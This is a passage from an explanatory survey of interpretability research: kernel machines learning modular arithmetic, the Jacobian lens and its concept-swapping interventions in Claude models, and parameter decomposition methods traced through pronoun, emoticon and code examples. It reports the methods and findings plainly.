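The matrix M determines which inputs count as similar, and the numbers αᵢ determine how much each stored example contributes to the answer. In an ordinary kernel machine M never changes. Mallinar and colleagues updated it repeatedly. Each time, they solved for the αᵢ that fit the training examples exactly, computed A for the resulting function, and used the square root of A as the new M.

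The task was arithmetic modulo 61, with each number written as 61 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. At the start, M was the identity, so two pairs were similar only if they had the same number in the same place. The pair (3, 5) had no similarity to (4, 4), although both add up to 8. The machine fitted every training example from the first round, but for about eight rounds it got almost no new examples right. Then its accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent, although M had improved steadily throughout. By the end, the block of M that relates the first number to the second was striped, with each row a copy of the one above, shifted by one place.

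To test whether the stripes were enough, the researchers made random matrices with the same kind of stripes and used them to transform the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine. It learned modular addition and multiplication, and outperformed the machines that had to learn the pattern. For multiplication, the stripes appear only after the numbers are reordered. Neural networks with one hidden layer developed similar stripes. Their WᵀW had a correlation of 0.924 to 0.955 with the square root of A, depending on the operation.

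The stripes are closely related to the circles Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer, because a striped matrix acts on each frequency separately. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices, trained on every possible pair, does the same trigonometric calculation as the transformer. The proof uses a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't quite cover the machine in their experiment.

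A kernel machine has no neurons or attention heads, yet it can use this representation of numbers. In a transformer, the representation's basis may be groups of neurons that each follow one frequency, while in the kernel machine it is M together with the stored examples. This is a good reason not to define a concept by the neurons that carry it, but those neurons are still worth looking for in a particular network, since a transformer has to do the calculation with the parts it has. The matrix also has a different role in each system, because the kernel machine uses M for every prediction, while a neural network never uses A, which an experimenter computes afterwards.

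*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis, reports that the kernel method, despite its similarity to neural networks, does significantly worse than they do when some training answers are wrong, when some numbers are much more common than others, or when the numbers have a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

### What a language model is disposed to say

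In a language model, one can ask which internal states make each word in the vocabulary more likely. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, answer this with the Jacobian lens, which they applied to several of Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each of several outputs. For each layer ℓ they computed

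J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is its final state at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final state into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. To read an activation, the researchers list the tokens whose directions match it best.

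The Jacobian lens keeps the sign of an effect, which the outer products in A discard. If a change in the activations raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the two effects cancel in the average. The average therefore reflects a general disposition to say the word more than the ways particular contexts use it. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats a middle layer's activations as the final state. It works well in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones.

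There are more token directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. They split an activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

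To test whether the models use this part, the researchers swapped the amounts of two token directions in an activation and left the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. It answered 6 when "spider" and "ant" were swapped, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which makes it unlikely that the "spider" direction contained a little of the answer "8".

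A reusable concept should also work in different questions. The researchers made the same exchange, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept had matched its token direction only weakly, so the model may represent small numbers in a form the lens doesn't capture.

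The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so that effect is expected. To test whether these directions matter more than others for the same concept, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each hidden step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step. They then split it into a J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Exchanging only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Exchanging only the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they also kept the J-space part from changing in later layers. The larger part of a concept's representation can therefore matter less for reasoning.

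A concept can affect the output without going through the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages. Removing the ten strongest token directions at every position also affected tasks unevenly. The most extensive version brought accuracy on questions with a hidden step close to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical.

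The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a mental state becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can access it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the interventions don't depend on the comparison to this theory.

The lens has directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so it could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens misses what is there. They regard the J-space as an approximation to whatever the models actually use.

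### Sensitive over which inputs?

If sensitivities were the basis of concepts, a concept would be a disposition to affect the output, much as fragility is a disposition to break. A vase on a shelf is fragile because it would break if it fell. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the Jacobian lens as a way to decode "computational dispositions".

Such a concept exists only relative to a set of inputs. Suppose x₂ is never positive in the sample for the network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A then has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0), so the concept that x₂ stands for is missing from A, although the neuron for x₂ and its weights are unchanged. For the same reason, a lens computed from ordinary prose might lack a concept that matters only in code.

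Monitoring a language model in this way would require little compute, because once J is known, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no gradients. Removing a concept would be less reliable, because a model that has lost the token direction for "Spanish" might be unable to name the language or reason about it but still write in it.

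## Gendered pronouns in a small language model: components of the weights

A direction for "Spanish" describes a model's activations, but not how the model computed them. We can know that a layer represents "princess" as female without knowing which weights put that information there, or which later weights use it to produce "her". Some researchers therefore look for concepts in the weights.

It is hard to decide how to divide a network's weights into parts, because a single weight is too small to mean much, and neurons and attention heads often do several jobs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons in several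 layers, but together they form one vector. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, while subtracting the vector should have no effect on other inputs.

### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues required that the components add up to the original weights, that the network need only a few of them on any input, and that each be as simple as possible. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then trains the highest-scoring ones to reproduce the output without the rest. A further penalty favours components that read from and write to few directions. In three toy networks, including the toy model of superposition, the method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors. But every component was as large as the network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times as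 much memory.

Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that requires less computation. It divides each weight matrix separately into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction, and trains a predictor to estimate which pieces the network needs for a given input. During training, the method weakens the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

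Christensen and Smith applied this version to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP, they found pieces that were active for only one of the athletes. Suppressing these made the model much less likely to name the right sport. When they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods", so they had found a link from the athlete to the sport rather than a general concept of golf.

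Random removal was too weak a test for whole language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that carefully chosen removals could make decompositions produced with random removal do worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging removals during training.

### Pieces, scores and removals

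The method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies u by the dot product of the incoming activations with v, so if the dot product is 3, the piece adds 3u to the output. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The matrix Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

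A separate network reads the model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with g = 1 stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 may be on, off or anything in between, and the model's output should stay nearly the same in every case. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible.

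Two penalties keep the description short. The first grows with the importance scores, so that the method marks few pieces as needed. The second discourages pieces that do several jobs by adding roughly n × log₂(1 + n) for a piece needed at n tokens. One piece needed at eight tokens adds about 25, whereas two pieces needed at four tokens each add about 19 in total.

### Two pieces that cancel

A small example shows why the output has to stay the same under every combination of removals. Suppose a network uses a single weight of 2 to turn femaleness into a higher score for "her". A bad decomposition might split this weight into three pieces: a 2 marked as needed only for "princess", a 2 marked as needed only for "queen", and a −2 marked as never needed. The three pieces add up to 2, as required.

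When the input is "princess", the "queen" piece and the −2 cancel, so removing both leaves the correct value of 2. This decomposition would therefore pass a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once, even though the network has one mechanism for both words. But removing only the −2 leaves 4, and removing only the "queen" piece leaves 0. Under the stricter test, all three pieces therefore count as needed for "princess", and keeping the weight whole requires fewer pieces.

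Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same trick. One could invent a separate component for every training text without examining the network, then add a final component so that they all sum to the network's weights. This lookup table would pass the all-at-once test perfectly without explaining anything about how the network works.

The stricter test should also prevent the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by giving the method between half and four times the usual number of pieces. The number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

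### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text, and then decomposed it. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so the decomposition covers about 28 million weights in 24 matrices. It started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed about 205 of them at each token.

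| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each piece at the strength of its importance score | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each version with an earlier stage of the original model's training. The original had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 per cent of its training. The percentages fall steeply because the loss improves very slowly late in training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier sparse autoencoder that recovered only 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Still, the model does better with the "unneeded" pieces partly on than with them off, so many of them must contribute a little.

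Deliberately chosen removals do far more damage. The researchers used an optimiser to search for the removals that would do the most damage when applied to a whole batch of 128 texts. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most about 10.8, so removing some combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces ruins the model's predictions.

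Even a correct decomposition may not be perfectly robust to the removal of inactive mechanisms. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly averages out. An optimiser could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically want to make.

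Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the pieces with transcoders, replacing all four of the model's MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, counted in any of three ways, the pieces raised the loss less. This comparison favoured the pieces, because the researchers had trained them to preserve the model's final output but had trained the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. In one setting, where every layer received the original model's activations, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 and the pieces by 0.42. But when each layer received the output of the replacements before it, transcoders trained in the first setting raised the loss by about 3. The pieces raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting.

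### From "princess" to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how the model makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces that matter for it, again using chosen removals, and kept 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece affects later ones. Two paths contribute most to "her".

One path carries gender from the vector for "princess" through two components of the first layer's MLP. In the last layer, one attention component reads the result at "princess", and a second writes it at "lost", where it raises the score of "her". Removing the second attention component from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost", passes through a third-layer MLP that responds to verbs, and makes object pronouns more likely.

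The query and key components in the gender path are active on almost every token and mostly make the model attend to the previous one, so the attention is not specific to gender. "Princess" is the previous word here, and a sentence with the noun further back would probably need another path. One of the first-layer components is also polysemantic. It responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, some of them scientific.

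For "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the search kept 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces from the princess sentence, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that respond to the verb, but the path for femaleness was missing. The pieces that carry information from "prince" are less specific and fire in both male and female contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model writes "his" unless something contradicts it. The switch to "his" after the removal in the princess sentence supports this. A further test would be to activate the female piece after "prince" and see whether the model writes "her".

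The case also shows that a small circuit can be misleading. When the researchers searched without random or chosen removals, they found six pieces that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. The same six worked for "The lady lost". But when an optimiser could switch other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces omit whatever keeps competing predictions down. With the 150 pieces, the probability under chosen removals was 0.443, much closer to the full model's but still below it. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many published circuits have the same weakness, because the researchers who found them did not search for damaging combinations.

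### Components that span heads

In this model, no rank-one component of the second layer's query or key matrices is confined to a single head. By itself this is weak evidence that the heads work together, because the method allows a component to span all the heads in a layer.

One of the six heads in the second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but several others also attend to recent tokens. A single piece of the query weights, which is needed at 96.7 per cent of tokens, has weight in many of these heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to share a mechanism for attending to recent tokens but copy largely different information, although Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence that they copy different information weak.

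Another, more selective operation detects phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mainly through two heads. It combines one query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" with two key pieces that respond to "it" and "there". The detection is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece reads one direction and writes another, a researcher should be able to change what it writes and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to a character such as ":" when it begins an emoticon, but hardly at all when it is ordinary punctuation. They chose one and replaced its output direction:

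W′ = W − uvᵀ + u′vᵀ

Here u′ lies along the direction for the letter "o", with its sign and size chosen to raise that letter's score. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

The researchers also trained small conventional updates to the same matrix for comparison. An update trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them. The edit is therefore good evidence that the description of this piece is accurate, though it does little to show that manual editing works better than training.

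### Recovering only chosen mechanisms

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs. Running the older method on those inputs alone would leave the pieces arbitrary in every direction the inputs don't use, so removing one could have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text. A few pieces must reproduce the output by themselves on the chosen inputs, while on ordinary text the remainder Δ stays fully on and handles everything else.

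They used the method on the four-layer model to recover the pieces that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on every other language, and on English it mostly predicted "the".

In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey studied two lines that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased the model's ability to complete that line and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the output directions in two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with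 "np". This is a stronger test than removal because training had not optimised for such swaps. They report that they tried only these two pairs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy case. They also warn that if a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method might find one and leave the other in Δ. Someone trying to delete a piece of knowledge would then remove only one copy.

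### One decomposition among several

Parameter decomposition meets a stricter standard than most methods that work on activations. The pieces must add up to the model's actual weights, and any subset of them forms a network with the same architecture, so the method can only explain the model with operations the model could perform. But the largest models in these studies are about the size of GPT-2 small, and the network that predicts the importance scores has, by its published dimensions, over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the four-layer model it helps to explain.

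The pieces also do poorly on the agreement test. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each piece with its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.48 for output directions, 0.52 for input directions and 0.28 for whole pieces, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. The targeted method was more consistent on the two lines of Python, especially for input directions.

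Part of the reason may be how Bushnaq and colleagues chose to measure simplicity. They used rank-one pieces and a penalty on frequent use as stand-ins, but have no reason to think these are the best ones. For instance, a mechanism that rotates the circle of weekdays needs at least two dimensions, so it would have to be a group of rank-one pieces. The researchers have a method for grouping pieces, but they rarely used it and did not tune it carefully.

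They call components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also think many different decompositions may be equally faithful. The weights are fixed, but they can be divided into components in different ways, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. A realist needs a reason to prefer one division, and at present that reason comes from the penalties.

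If components of the weights were the basis of concepts, a concept would be a lasting ability to turn one pattern into another. In the pronoun case, the concept "female" would be a chain of these components, and part of it might lie in the vector for "princess", which the decomposition leaves out.

A researcher could monitor a piece by computing one weighted sum per token, but the sum would not show whether the model's output depended on that piece. For example, the query piece for "is" responds strongly in "she is", where the model usually doesn't use it. Deleting a concept would be simpler, because the researcher could subtract its pieces from the weights just once. The importance scores would also indicate in advance which texts the deletion should not affect, provided they remain accurate for combinations of removals that nobody has tried.
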